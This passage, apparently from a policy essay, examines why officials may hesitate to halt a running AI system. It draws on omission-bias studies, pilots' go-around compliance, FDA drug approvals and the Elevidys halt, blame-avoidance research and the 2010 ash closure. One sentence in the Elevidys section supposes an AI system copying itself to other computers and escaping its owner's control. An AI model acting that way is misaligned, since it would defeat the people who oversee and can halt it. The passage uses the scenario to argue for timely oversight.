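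So an official has a better philosophical excuse for inaction than a company, though that excuse weakens if the official approved the system's release. The company's excuse for halting also weakens if customers have come to rely on the service, for the reason Sulmasy and Sugarman give. Jonathan Bennett, whose work Ritov and Baron cite, would excuse neither the official nor the company, because both knew they could have chosen otherwise.

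### One AI system, four halts

Suppose the same AI system could stop on the same day in any of four ways. In each case it is already running, so continuing is the status quo. The last column gives predictions based on the experiments above.

| How the system stops | If everyone does nothing | What needs a signature | What observers would probably call the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official presses stop | It runs | Halting | Continuing |
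| Its licence lapses unless someone renews it | It stops | Continuing | Halting |
| A supplier declines to renew its power or cloud contract | It stops, unless the contract renews automatically | Continuing, though a refusal may need a letter | Halting, with some doubt |
| A scheduled pause takes effect unless someone cancels it | It stops | Continuing | Halting |

Ordering a running technology to shut down is an act, but letting its licence lapse looks like an omission, unless the company applied for renewal and an official wrote back to refuse. If the authority has always renewed such licences, letting one lapse would also be unusual, and Prentice and Koehler's jurors blamed people for unusual choices, whether those choices were acts or omissions.

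Power and cloud contracts are harder to classify, because whether cutting off supply is an act or an omission depends on a clause that outsiders may never read. If the contract ends by itself, the supplier can stop the system by staying silent. If it renews automatically, the supplier has to give notice, which is an act. Either way, the supplier is withholding its own electricity or computers, which Woollard would probably treat as allowing harm. The supplier could also give a commercial reason and never mention danger, so the public might not realize that it made a safety decision.

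The scheduled pause most closely resembles Ritov and Baron's last experiment. But someone had to set the schedule, and if the pause turns out to have been unnecessary, critics can blame that person instead of the official who let it begin.

The default could greatly change the halting threshold. In the earlier example, halting was the act, so omission bias multiplied the official's blame for a false alarm by 1.8, and the threshold was about 31%. If the licence lapses by default, renewing it is the act, so the 1.8 multiplies the blame for a miss instead. The threshold becomes 1 / (1 + 7.2), or about 12%. An official who put the chance of disaster at 20% would therefore let the licence lapse, but would not order a halt if the technology kept running by default.

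That is an improvement for a $10 trillion disaster, although 12% is still about 120 times society's threshold. For a $40 billion disaster, where 20% was the right threshold, the official would now halt too readily. Ritov and Baron similarly worry that sunset laws, which expire unless lawmakers renew them, may go too far in opposing the status quo.

Calling a stop order a "pause" would probably do little to reduce blame, since the official still has to sign it. Changing the default could reduce blame, but only while the halt seems to have happened by itself. In the earlier game, bystanders were lenient towards players who let the clock run out, but not towards those who chose the same result. A leaked memo advising the official to let the licence lapse could remove that leniency by making the halt look deliberate. Neither Ritov and Baron nor Tetlock and Boettger measured blame for halts like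 these. A direct test would be to give separate groups different versions of the halt, all ending in the same false alarm, and compare how much each group blamed the official.

### Pilots who land when the rules say stop

A legislature could instead impose a duty to halt. The EU's AI Act already requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to suspend it in some circumstances. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that the Act does not specify who may order the suspension or on what evidence. But even a clear and specific duty may not be enough.

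Airlines generally require pilots to abandon a landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around, if the approach is unstable below a set height, for example because the aircraft is too fast or off its flight path. According to Perez, only about 3% of unstable approaches end in the required go-around. Perez cites *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the Flight Safety Foundation. It drew on earlier work by Burin, Klinect and Pursey, which indicated that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue to land in 95% to 97% of those cases.

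Blajev and Curtis call the underlying studies somewhat subjective, but they heard off the record that organisations that track compliance mostly find rates of 3% to 5%, with a couple of airlines close to 100%. As a rough check, *Real-Time Go-Around Prediction* (2024) reports that go-arounds for any reason made up 0.3% of arrivals at 30 major US airports in the 2017–19 financial years and 0.4% in 2021–22. If 4% of approaches there were unstable, at most about a tenth of those unstable approaches can have ended in a go-around.

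Blajev and Curtis used a survey of 2,340 pilots to compare landings from unstable approaches with go-arounds. Pilots who had experienced both were asked to recall one or the other, chosen at random. Those who recalled landing rated the risk of the instability 2.4 out of 6, compared with 4.2 among those who recalled going around. The two groups were equally confident in their ability to go around. Some of the gap in risk ratings may come from memory, because the events were about three years old on average and a safe landing can make an approach seem less dangerous afterwards.

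Fear of being reprimanded for a go-around explains little of why pilots land from unstable approaches. Between 3% and 7% of pilots, depending on the group, said their company reprimanded go-arounds, while 43% to 50% said it reprimanded unstable approaches. Pilots still landed, perhaps in part because managers seldom noticed. Managers who gave an estimate put their own company's compliance with the go-around rule at 34% on average, roughly ten times the industry figure. Blajev and Curtis conclude that landing from an unstable approach had become normal. If so, a written rule does not protect the person who stops unless colleagues follow it, and the same applies to OpenAI's rule about pausing training after an alert.

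Pilots also considered the criteria unrealistic, with some justification. Blajev and Curtis accept that existing guidance may call for go-arounds on very low-risk approaches, and crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome. Some of the 97% were probably right to land. But the Flight Safety Foundation found that a go-around could have prevented 83% of the runway excursions (accidents in which an aircraft leaves the runway) over 16 years.

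People can fail to stop a machine even when they need no expertise or permission. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026, with his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. A few tried to pull him free, but none pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot prove that the campaign worked, but they suggest that some people fail to stop a machine because they do not think to.

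Blajev and Curtis recommend automated alerts for pilots and a change to what crew members say aloud. Under many procedures, a crew member speaks up only if something is wrong, so silence can mean that all is well, that nobody noticed a problem, or that a junior pilot was afraid to challenge the captain. If the crew must make a call on every approach, they can treat a missing call as a warning.

OpenAI's rule still relies on staff to pause the run when they cannot rule out danger within 30 minutes. If the run paused automatically at that point unless a named person signed to continue it, it would no longer keep going because an employee froze or hoped the problem would go away.

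## Regulators' errors: drug approval and drug withdrawal

Economists and former officials have argued for fifty years that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs too slowly because its staff fear blame. If the same fear governed withdrawals, the FDA would also be too quick to take drugs off the market, and an official who could shut down an AI system might be too quick to do so.

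### The case that the FDA is too cautious

The standard argument has five steps.

1. When a drug that the FDA approved harms people, doctors and journalists can identify the victims and point to the officials who approved it.
2. When the FDA delays a good drug, some patients die who would have lived, but their families rarely know that the drug would have saved them.
3. Officials therefore expect more blame for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one.
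4. Officials want to avoid blame.
5. So they demand more evidence than patients' interests justify.

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, gave the best-known testimony for the third step. He said in 1974 that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count. Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA for about fifteen years, made a similar point in Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin* (2010), writing that approving a harmful product can be "a career killer" for the officials involved, while keeping a good one from patients is "usually a nonevent". FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) uses the term "invisible graveyard" for the patients who die waiting.

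In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) recall a training course they gave to FDA officials in the early 1980s. They asked why the officials would not base decisions on estimated risks when the evidence was uncertain. The most common answer was that nobody wanted to be responsible for the next thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in Europe. Viscusi also asked 91 state judges to imagine running a drug company and choosing between two drugs. The old drug killed 1 patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new drug was 1 in 150,000, but scientists' guesses ranged from zero to 1 in 50,000. Although the new drug was probably safer, 57% of the judges chose the old one, mostly because they expected an uncertain risk to bring more lawsuits.

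Viscusi and Zeckhauser express the bias as a weight. Suppose a drug raises a patient's chance of survival by *i* through its benefits and lowers it by *r* through its side effects. A patient who only wants to survive takes the drug whenever *i* > *r*. Someone who counts a death from the drug *w* times as heavily takes it only when *i* > *wr*. At *w* = 1.5, a drug that saves 15 patients in 100 and kills 10 is borderline, although five more of every 100 patients survive with it.

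When Zeckhauser's wife had breast cancer, her doctors were reluctant to offer a bone marrow transplant that killed 4% of patients. When the couple pressed them to estimate the benefit, they guessed that it would raise her chance of survival by 10 percentage points. She had the transplant and recovered, but randomised trials later found that such transplants improved survival in breast cancer little or not at all. A patient can reasonably act on a guess, but a regulator who routinely did so would approve many treatments that do not work.

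The five steps do not quite establish their conclusion. Fearing a miss more than a false alarm makes an official too cautious only if the gap in blame is wider than the gap in harm, so testing the conclusion requires measuring the harm from both kinds of error.

A 1962 US law required companies to prove that new drugs worked, as well as that they were safe. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half after the law passed, and he estimated that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on their medicines. Fewer new drugs also appeared in other countries in those years, so the law was probably not the only cause.

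Most people who make this argument want lighter regulation. Peltzman thought the market had punished sellers of useless drugs well enough before 1962. Miller favours contracting out reviews to private experts. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally opposes heavy regulation, says fear of blame has led the FDA to demand certainty that products will do no harm. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would keep the agency but have it approve more drugs with uncertain effects and monitor them afterwards. They concede that outsiders cannot easily see how the FDA balances safety against benefit.

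The FDA's tolerance of "off-label" prescribing fits the blame explanation well. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a condition the FDA never reviewed it for. A survey of office-based doctors in 2001 implied about 150 million such uses, 73% of them with little or no scientific support. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that the agency mostly tolerates this, although it shuns uncertainty when it approves drugs. No FDA official signs for an off-label prescription, so none is likely to be blamed if it causes harm. But the FDA also has little authority over how doctors practise, which would explain the same restraint without any fear of blame.

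### Measuring the bias

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, compared the harm from the two errors disease by disease. A company testing a drug usually has to produce a result that a useless drug would achieve by chance no more than 2.5% of the time. They asked what pass mark would minimise harm to patients.

They measured harm on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug with side effects costs each patient 0.07, their estimate of the average harm from medical treatment in the United States. Rejecting a drug that works costs each patient the severity of the disease, which they calculated as

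severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease).

They then chose the trial size and pass mark that minimized expected harm, assuming an even chance that the drug worked. Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, so rejecting a good drug does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one, and the best pass mark is very lenient. Prostate cancer has a severity of 0.05, which is less than the harm from side effects, so the best pass mark is strict.

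| Disease | People with it, US, 2010 | Severity | Best pass mark | The usual 2.5% is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23,000 | 0.71 | 27.9% | too strict |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 78,000 | 0.49 | 16.6% | too strict |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5.1 million | 0.18 | 5.1% | too strict |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 8.9 million | 0.12 | 3.3% | too strict |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 32.4 million | 0.06 | 1.5% | too lenient |
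| Breast cancer | 3.9 million | 0.05 | 1.4% | too lenient |
| Diabetes | 23.7 million | 0.05 | 1.3% | too lenient |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7 million | 0.05 | 1.2% | too lenient |
| Chronic kidney disease | 9.9 million | 0.04 | 1.1% | too lenient |

The usual pass mark was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the analysis and too lenient for the other five, but those five account for about 74 million of the 97 million cases (a person with two diseases is counted twice). Whether the FDA looks too cautious therefore depends on whether one counts diseases or cases. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gave similar ranges: 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

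The FDA's real standard may be much stricter than 2.5%, because it usually wants two successful trials. A useless drug would pass two trials at 2.5% only once in 1,600 attempts, which is stricter than the optimal threshold in the analysis for any disease on the list. But the agency sometimes accepts less evidence for serious diseases, where the optimal threshold is more lenient.

The results also depend on the assumption that a drug has an even chance of working. If only one drug in four worked and the trials stayed the same size, the formula would lower the best pass mark for pancreatic cancer to about 16%, and the usual 2.5% would be too lenient for 13 of the 25 diseases. Using a single figure for side effects is another weakness, because an average doesn't capture the harm done by a drug like thalidomide.

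Companies do some of the screening themselves, because trials are expensive. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) uses an estimate of $200 million for a final-stage trial. At a 2.5% pass mark, a company that knew its drug was useless would expect to lose money on that trial unless approval were worth more than $8 billion. Because companies have little reason to test useless drugs with modest sales, the paper suggests that the FDA might loosen its pass mark for less lucrative drugs.

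### A reputation before several audiences

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, gives a different account of what officials fear. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that the FDA protects its reputation with several audiences, including Congress, the courts, drug companies, patients and the press. According to Miller's review in Issues in Science and Technology, these audiences judge whether the agency gets the answer right, has the expertise to do so, follows proper procedure, shows compassion and resists improper influence.

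On Carpenter's account, the blame for each error depends on who is watching and how well they have organised. Consumer advocates can punish a bad approval, and patients can punish a delay. Miller thinks this explains little about what motivates regulators, since in his experience officials win their colleagues' esteem by refusing anything that might do harm. The two accounts agree as long as the loudest audience fears dangerous drugs. When patients are loud too, Miller would still expect officials to refuse, whereas on Carpenter's theory they might give way.

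Carpenter and Michael Ting also developed a mathematical model in which a regulator makes both errors without any fear of blame. A company has private information about whether its drug is of high or low quality. It can pay for up to two public trials, then submit the drug or give up. The regulator sees only the trial results. A company with a poor drug will sometimes submit it after one lucky result, and the regulator cannot tell it from a better drug with the same result. The regulator rejects some submissions to discourage this bluffing, so it rejects some good drugs and still approves some bad ones.

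In the model, small companies find trials expensive, so those with poor drugs are tempted to submit early. The regulator therefore distrusts early submissions from small companies and rejects more of their good drugs. Bad approvals after short testing come more often from large companies. After long testing the pattern reverses, because the regulator assumes that a small company would not have paid for so many trials unless its drug was good.

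Carpenter and Ting tested this on 1,071 drugs that the FDA had approved, 6.1% of which were later withdrawn from the market in at least one other highly developed country. Among large companies' drugs with long development times, a one-standard-deviation rise in the company's experience was associated with a rate of such withdrawals 9 percentage points lower, as the model predicts. The evidence for drugs with short development times was weaker. In a separate sample, where they treated later safety changes to a drug's label as the sign of a bad approval, the predicted pattern was statistically clear only in a group of 18 drugs.

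The researchers measured only bad approvals because nearly every drug that succeeds abroad eventually reaches the United States, which left too few wrongly rejected drugs to analyse. The FDA's false alarms are mostly delays, which are hard to count and hard for patients to notice.

### How the blame has moved

Thalidomide shows that an official can earn public credit for blocking a drug. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell it. At the time, a new drug could go on sale automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so doing nothing meant approval. Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer, objected repeatedly because she thought the evidence of safety was inadequate. She was still holding the drug back in November 1961, when its German manufacturer withdrew it after reports of birth defects. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August 1962. Two months later, Congress required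 FDA approval before any new drug could go on sale, after which doing nothing kept a drug off the market.

Kelsey received credit because the harm in other countries showed what would have happened without her. Around 10,000 children were born with severe defects where the drug was on sale, and very few in the United States. An official who halted a technology everywhere at once would have no such comparison.

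In the 1980s, AIDS activists made the victims of slow drug approval visible. People with HIV knew which drugs they were waiting for and roughly how long they had to live. On October 11, 1988, they held the "Seize Control of the FDA" protest. Two weeks later, Viscusi and Zeckhauser report, the agency announced a faster approval process for HIV drugs. Officials had probably begun work on it before the protest, since two weeks is a short time to write new rules, but activists had already been pressing them by then. Patients without a movement behind them had less success. Abigail Burroughs's family failed to get her an unapproved cancer drug, and in 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that patients have no constitutional right to such drugs.

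Delay became even more visible in 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for faster reviews. The agency agreed to hire 600 more examiners and, by 1997, to review 90% of standard new drugs within 12 months and 90% of priority drugs within six. Anyone can see a missed deadline, and the agency estimated that companies might earn $10 million for each extra month on the market. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003. Before the 1992 law, the FDA was the first regulator to approve 28% of new American drugs. After further legislation in 1997, it was first for 50%. The claim that Americans wait longer than everyone else is therefore much weaker than it was in Schmidt's day.

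Faster reviews seem to have led to more harm from approved drugs. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite Mary Olson's study of 381 drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004, which linked longer reviews to fewer adverse reactions and accelerated approval to more adverse reactions. They add that riskier drugs probably get longer reviews, which would hide part of the effect. Carpenter and two medical colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of their data.

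### Drugs already in use

Viscusi and Zeckhauser think the FDA should prefer an uncertain drug to a familiar one with the same average risk, because it can learn from the drug's use and withdraw it if it turns out badly. In their example, an old treatment works half the time. Nobody knows how often the new one works, so at first it also has an even chance. A patient who uses the old treatment for two rounds averages one success. A patient who tries the new one, and returns to the old one if it fails, averages about 1.08. The whole gain comes from switching back after a failure, because a patient who stayed on the new treatment regardless would also average one success.

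Viscusi and Zeckhauser doubt that the FDA is willing enough to withdraw drugs, because agencies dislike admitting past errors and patients often want to keep a drug they already take. They cite Avandia, a diabetes drug that stayed on the American market after studies linked it to heart attacks, while Europe withdrew it. The example is weaker now, because the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on Avandia in 2013 after a fresh analysis of a large trial found no clear increase in heart attacks. When researchers counted, the FDA or the manufacturers had withdrawn only 16 of the 548 new drugs approved between 1975 and 1999. Viscusi and Zeckhauser regard a very low withdrawal rate as a sign of overly strict approval, but it could equally mean that dangerous drugs stay on sale.

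### Elevidys, July 2025

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease, mostly of boys, that gradually destroys the muscles. Elevidys, a treatment made by Sarepta Therapeutics, uses a virus to deliver a gene for a shortened version of the muscle protein that patients lack. The FDA approved it in June 2023 for children aged 4 and 5 who could still walk, and in June 2024 widened the approval to patients aged 4 and over, including those who could not walk. Both times, Peter Marks, who ran the division responsible, overruled staff who doubted that the treatment worked. By May 2025 Vinay Prasad, a critic of those approvals, had replaced him.

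In March 2025 a boy died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, and a second patient died in June. Neither could walk, and in June Sarepta stopped shipping the drug for patients unable to walk. A third patient, aged 51, then died after receiving an experimental Sarepta gene therapy for a different muscle disease. That therapy used the same type of virus as Elevidys, but Sarepta (2025) stressed that the dose and manufacturing process were different. The company said it had told the FDA on June 20 that the patient's condition was life-threatening, and on July 3 that the patient had died.

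On Friday, July 18, FDA leaders met with Sarepta and asked it to stop all shipments, including those for patients who could walk. Sarepta refused, and the FDA announced the request and the refusal that day. The FDA also halted Sarepta's trials of gene therapies for the 51-year-old's disease. According to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *ELEVIDYS Update* (2025), the company said it had seen no new safety problem among patients who could walk and would keep supplying them.

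The FDA can suspend the licence of a biological product it considers a danger to health. Instead, it asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, which avoided the need to defend a formal finding and left Sarepta to stop the drug. Sarepta gave way on Monday, July 21, and stopped shipments at the close of business the next day. BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys* attributed the change of mind to the company's need for a good working relationship with its regulator.

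Parents could see at once the harm the halt might do. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Update on ELEVIDYS Shipments in the U.S* (2025) called the previous few days "unsettling for the Duchenne community". Duchenne keeps getting worse, and a boy who lost the ability to walk during a long halt would probably not regain it. His family would know which decision had delayed his treatment, unlike the families of patients in the invisible graveyard.

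On July 28, the FDA recommended that Sarepta resume shipments of Elevidys to patients who could walk, after a six-day halt. The agency had investigated the June 7 death of an 8-year-old boy in Brazil and concluded that Elevidys was not the cause, CGTLive reported. But Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* pointed out that the agency had not addressed the three deaths that prompted its request to halt shipments.

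Prasad left the FDA on July 29. Laura Loomer, an activist close to President Trump, had attacked him as disloyal, and press reports also described complaints from Republican politicians who favour wider access to experimental drugs. The health department said he did not want to be a distraction and wanted to spend more time with his family. He returned on August 9 at the agency's request. The timing suggests that the halt led to his temporary departure, but he had also made enemies over vaccines and his past political statements, and it is not publicly known which complaint mattered most.

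In November 2025, the FDA put its most serious warning on Elevidys and restricted its approval to patients aged 4 and over who can walk, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment*. The halt has therefore lasted for patients who cannot walk. For the others it looks more like a false alarm, although the warning covers them too and a six-day pause provides little evidence about the drug's safety. In January 2026, Sarepta reported that after three years treated patients had declined 70% and 73% more slowly on two movement tests than a comparison group from outside the trial. This is weaker evidence than a placebo comparison.

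Sarepta (2026) said it began dosing in April in a trial of about 25 patients who cannot walk. The trial adds a drug that suppresses the immune system to protect the liver. If it succeeds, the company hopes to supply Elevidys to such patients again. Sales of Elevidys were $102 million in the first quarter of 2026. *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) reported that sales were declining by July, when the company appointed a new chief executive. By mid-2026 both Prasad and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, had left the agency. BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs* quoted analysts who thought their departure might make the FDA more lenient towards treatments for rare diseases.

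### From approving to halting

Before approval, the visibility of drug deaths and omission bias both encourage an official to say no. After approval, visible deaths still favor stopping the drug, but omission bias favors leaving it on sale, because withdrawing it is an act. Patients who lose the drug also know what they have lost. Suppose the official in the earlier example expects a miss to bring four times the blame of a false alarm while the drug is awaiting approval, and equal blame once patients depend on it. The risk of disaster above which the official would block the drug then rises from 20% to 50%. At a 30% risk, the official would refuse to approve the drug but would leave it on sale if it were already approved. The FDA's caution about new drugs is therefore poor evidence that officials would be quick to halt a running AI system.

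Elevidys is an extreme case of dependence, because Duchenne families are well organised and have few other treatments. An AI system would have far more users, and they would notice a halt just as quickly, but many could switch to a competitor. A company that could not switch because it had built its operations around one system would be closer to the position of the Duchenne families.

The information problem in Carpenter and Ting's model applies to both approval and withdrawal, because a company usually knows more than the regulator about its own product. The FDA learned from Sarepta about the third death, and an official overseeing an AI company would often depend on the company for information in the same way.

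Viscusi and Zeckhauser's advice to approve uncertain drugs and learn from their use applies less well to AI. It works for drugs because a bad one usually harms a few patients at a time, so the regulator has a chance to stop it before it harms many more. Three deaths were enough to start the Elevidys halt. If an AI system's first serious failure could be a catastrophe, the power to withdraw it afterwards is worth much less. Speed also matters more with AI. Shipments of Elevidys continued for four days after the FDA asked Sarepta to stop them, but this put a limited number of patients at risk because the drug is given once, in a clinic. In four days, an AI system that was copying itself to other computers could get out of its owner's control.

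## Political blame: halts that cost officials and halts that did not

Vinay Prasad left the FDA the day after it ended a six-day halt of one drug. The officials who closed much of Europe's airspace for about as long in April 2010 kept their jobs. Blame avoidance means choosing policies, procedures or words to escape blame, even if the public is worse off. Research on it offers some reasons why officials suffer for one halt and not for another.

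### How officials avoid blame

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to negativity bias among voters, who react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians who fear blame keep awkward subjects off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass decisions to others or join whichever side is winning.

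False alarms and misses both cause losses, so negativity bias alone does not determine which error an official should fear. But voters notice closed factories or cancelled flights more than a disaster that never happened, so they may blame an official for a halt even when ordering it was right.

The political scientist Christopher Hood sorts the methods of avoiding blame into three kinds. Presentational strategies are attempts to change how the public sees an event, through excuses, justifications or a new framing. Agency strategies move responsibility to someone else. For example, ministers who must decide whether to release dangerous prisoners early often rely on a commission of experts. Policy strategies use rules that leave the official little discretion, such as a benefit that rises automatically with inflation.

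Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, add that officials need different methods of avoiding blame once a controversy has begun. Beforehand, they can adjust policies and delegate decisions, both to keep trouble off the agenda and to have others to blame if it arrives. Afterwards it is usually too late for that, and a hurried delegation convinces nobody, so officials fall back on arguments, inquiries, symbolic reforms or demoting a subordinate. But an official who has delegated a decision cannot claim the credit if it turns out well.

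This scheme can be applied to the official's halting threshold. The blame an official expects for an error depends on the chance that it becomes a public controversy, the chance that the controversy then harms the official, and how much harm it does. The official who expects a miss to bring four times the blame of a false alarm halts at a 20% risk of disaster. If a quiet procedure, such as letting a licence lapse, cut the chance of controversy over a false alarm by 90%, the threshold would fall to about 2%. If the official instead set up a committee that would take half the blame for a miss, the threshold would rise to 33%. Blame avoidance can therefore make an official quicker or slower to halt, depending on which error the official has found a way to be blamed less for.

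Elected politicians also blame others for poor results. Schönhage, Bækgaard and Geys (2023), in *The politics of distributing blame and credit*, described local school results to 1,073 Norwegian local politicians as either good or poor, then asked who was responsible. The politicians mostly named school staff in both cases, but when results were poor they put more responsibility on higher levels of government, especially if their own party was not in the national government. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes research by Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan in which elected officials became more willing to hold public managers responsible after seeing performance data, but only if the data showed poor performance. A civil servant who recommends a halt can expect similar treatment from a minister if it turns out badly.

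### Credit for prevention

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares presidential votes with federal disaster spending in 3,141 counties at the five elections from 1988 to 2004 to measure what American voters reward. It separates relief, mostly payments to victims after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood protection, training and emergency planning. It follows each county over time and allows for national swings, so fixed differences between counties cannot explain the results.

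When a county went from no disaster relief to $20 per resident, the president's party gained about one percentage point of the vote there. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Federal spending fit this pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that 1% more preparedness spending reduced damage over the next election cycle by about 0.1%. Because the damage was much larger than the spending, each dollar saved about $7.37 in a single cycle, and about $15 once they counted later years. The margin of error on the first figure runs from about $1.60 to $13, and both figures are rough averages over past projects, so the next project might save less.

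Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters may be indifferent to precautions partly because the benefit can arrive after the official who took them has left office. The benefit of a halt can also come that late.

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a mathematical model in which voters are fully rational and still fail to reward prevention. The argument goes roughly like this:

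1. Politicians know their own motives, but voters do not. Some politicians want to protect the public, and others would gain privately from the spending, for example by steering contracts to friends.
2. Voters can see that a politician is spending money on prevention but cannot easily tell whether the danger justifies it.
3. Self-interested politicians are keener to spend, so voters treat high spending as a sign of bad motives.
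4. Politicians who do want to protect the public spend less than they should, to avoid looking self-interested.
5. Voters know that they are getting too little prevention, but they re-elect these politicians at very high rates, because low spending reassures them about motives.
6. A politician who spent more would lose votes.

A halt can arouse the same suspicion. Adam Thierer fears that officials would misuse a power to shut down AI, a fear that is partly about their motives. Anyone who shares it will see a shutdown as evidence about the official's motives as well as about the danger. The comparison with construction contracts is loose, though, because officials can rarely profit from a halt as they could from a contract.

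Other evidence suggests that voters like prevention when they hear about it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to give prevention priority over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. People also rated a hypothetical governor seeking re-election, who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending or refused to do so. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief, and raised the share who would definitely vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

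Gilens and colleagues checked this against real votes. Voters approved 82% of the 11 state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures put on the ballot between 1990 and 2022, compared with 75% of all referendums that legislatures put on state ballots over a similar period. Eleven referendums are too few to show that prevention is more popular than other causes, but the results give little sign that voters are hostile to it.

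The two sets of results are compatible. Survey respondents learned exactly what the governor had done, whereas real voters seldom hear about a new drainage system. Gilens and colleagues suggest that politicians underestimate the demand for prevention and so do little to publicise their prevention work. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says officials are unlikely to face a backlash if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation of the losses it will avoid.

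An official who orders a halt is noticed more easily than one who builds a drainage system, because a halt gets far more publicity. But most of that publicity is about the people the halt hurts, and the official still has to convince everyone else that the danger was real.

### Leaders who act, and leaders who apologise

Once the public can see a problem, it may want leaders to act. In *Responding to problems*, Olsen (2017) ran two experiments within a representative sample of 2,007 Danish citizens, who judged policymakers faced with a problem. In both, people rated action above inaction, whether or not the action worked. Olsen attributes this preference, which is the opposite of omission bias, to a "norm of action" when performance is poor.

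The difference probably arises because Olsen's policymakers already had a visible problem to fix, while people in the vaccination studies were deciding whether to introduce a new danger to remove an old one. If so, omission bias will work against halting a technology before it has caused harm, and the norm of action will favor halting it after a first accident. The early popularity of COVID-19 lockdowns fits this pattern, since people were already dying. But Olsen did not test halts, and fixing a failing service, unlike halting a technology, does not usually take anything away from anyone.

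A leader who has made a mistake may also do better by admitting it. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, ran survey experiments on a representative American panel and on volunteers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants read about a crisis, and some also read that an elected executive had accepted responsibility or blamed others. Leaders who accepted responsibility kept more public support than those who blamed others, whatever the severity of the crisis or the leader's party. Blaming others either did not help leaders or hurt them.

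Miller and Reeves explain the result by showing that people saw someone who took the blame as a better leader. The result qualifies Weaver's list of strategies, but passing a decision to others beforehand might still work even if blaming them afterwards fails. The experiments also tested only what a leader said about a crisis, and the participants had lost nothing in it. People who had, such as a farmer whose business failed, may be less forgiving.

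### Volcanic ash, April 2010

On April 14, 2010, the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began throwing fine ash high into the air, and the wind carried it over Europe. International guidance was for pilots to avoid ash altogether. In 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet had lost power in all four engines after flying through ash over Indonesia, though the crew restarted enough of them to land. From April 15, national authorities closed most of northern Europe's airspace for about six days. Airlines cancelled roughly 100,000 flights, disrupting travel for some 10 million passengers.

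The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, put their lost revenue at $1.7 billion. European law also required airlines to pay for stranded passengers' hotels and meals. The association's head, Giovanni Bisignani, accused governments of relying on theoretical models instead of assessing the risk. Willie Walsh, the chief executive of British Airways, joined a test flight to support this criticism. On April 20 the British regulator adopted a limit that allowed aircraft to fly through thin ash, and the airspace reopened.

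The airlines had changed the rule, but the officials who had applied the old one kept their jobs. Andrew Haines, who ran Britain's Civil Aviation Authority at the time, stayed for another eight years. He and his counterparts in many countries had all followed existing guidance at the same time, so critics had no single official to blame. In Hood's terms the guidance worked as a policy strategy for avoiding blame, though its purpose was to protect aircraft. The delay had also caused no identifiable deaths.

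It is still unclear whether the closure was a false alarm. Gislason and colleagues, a team of Icelandic and Danish scientists, reported in 2011 that the ash was unusually sharp and abrasive and that concern for aircraft had been justified. But they studied the particles rather than engines in flight, and nobody knows how many aircraft would have been damaged if flights had continued.

### Danish mink, November 2020

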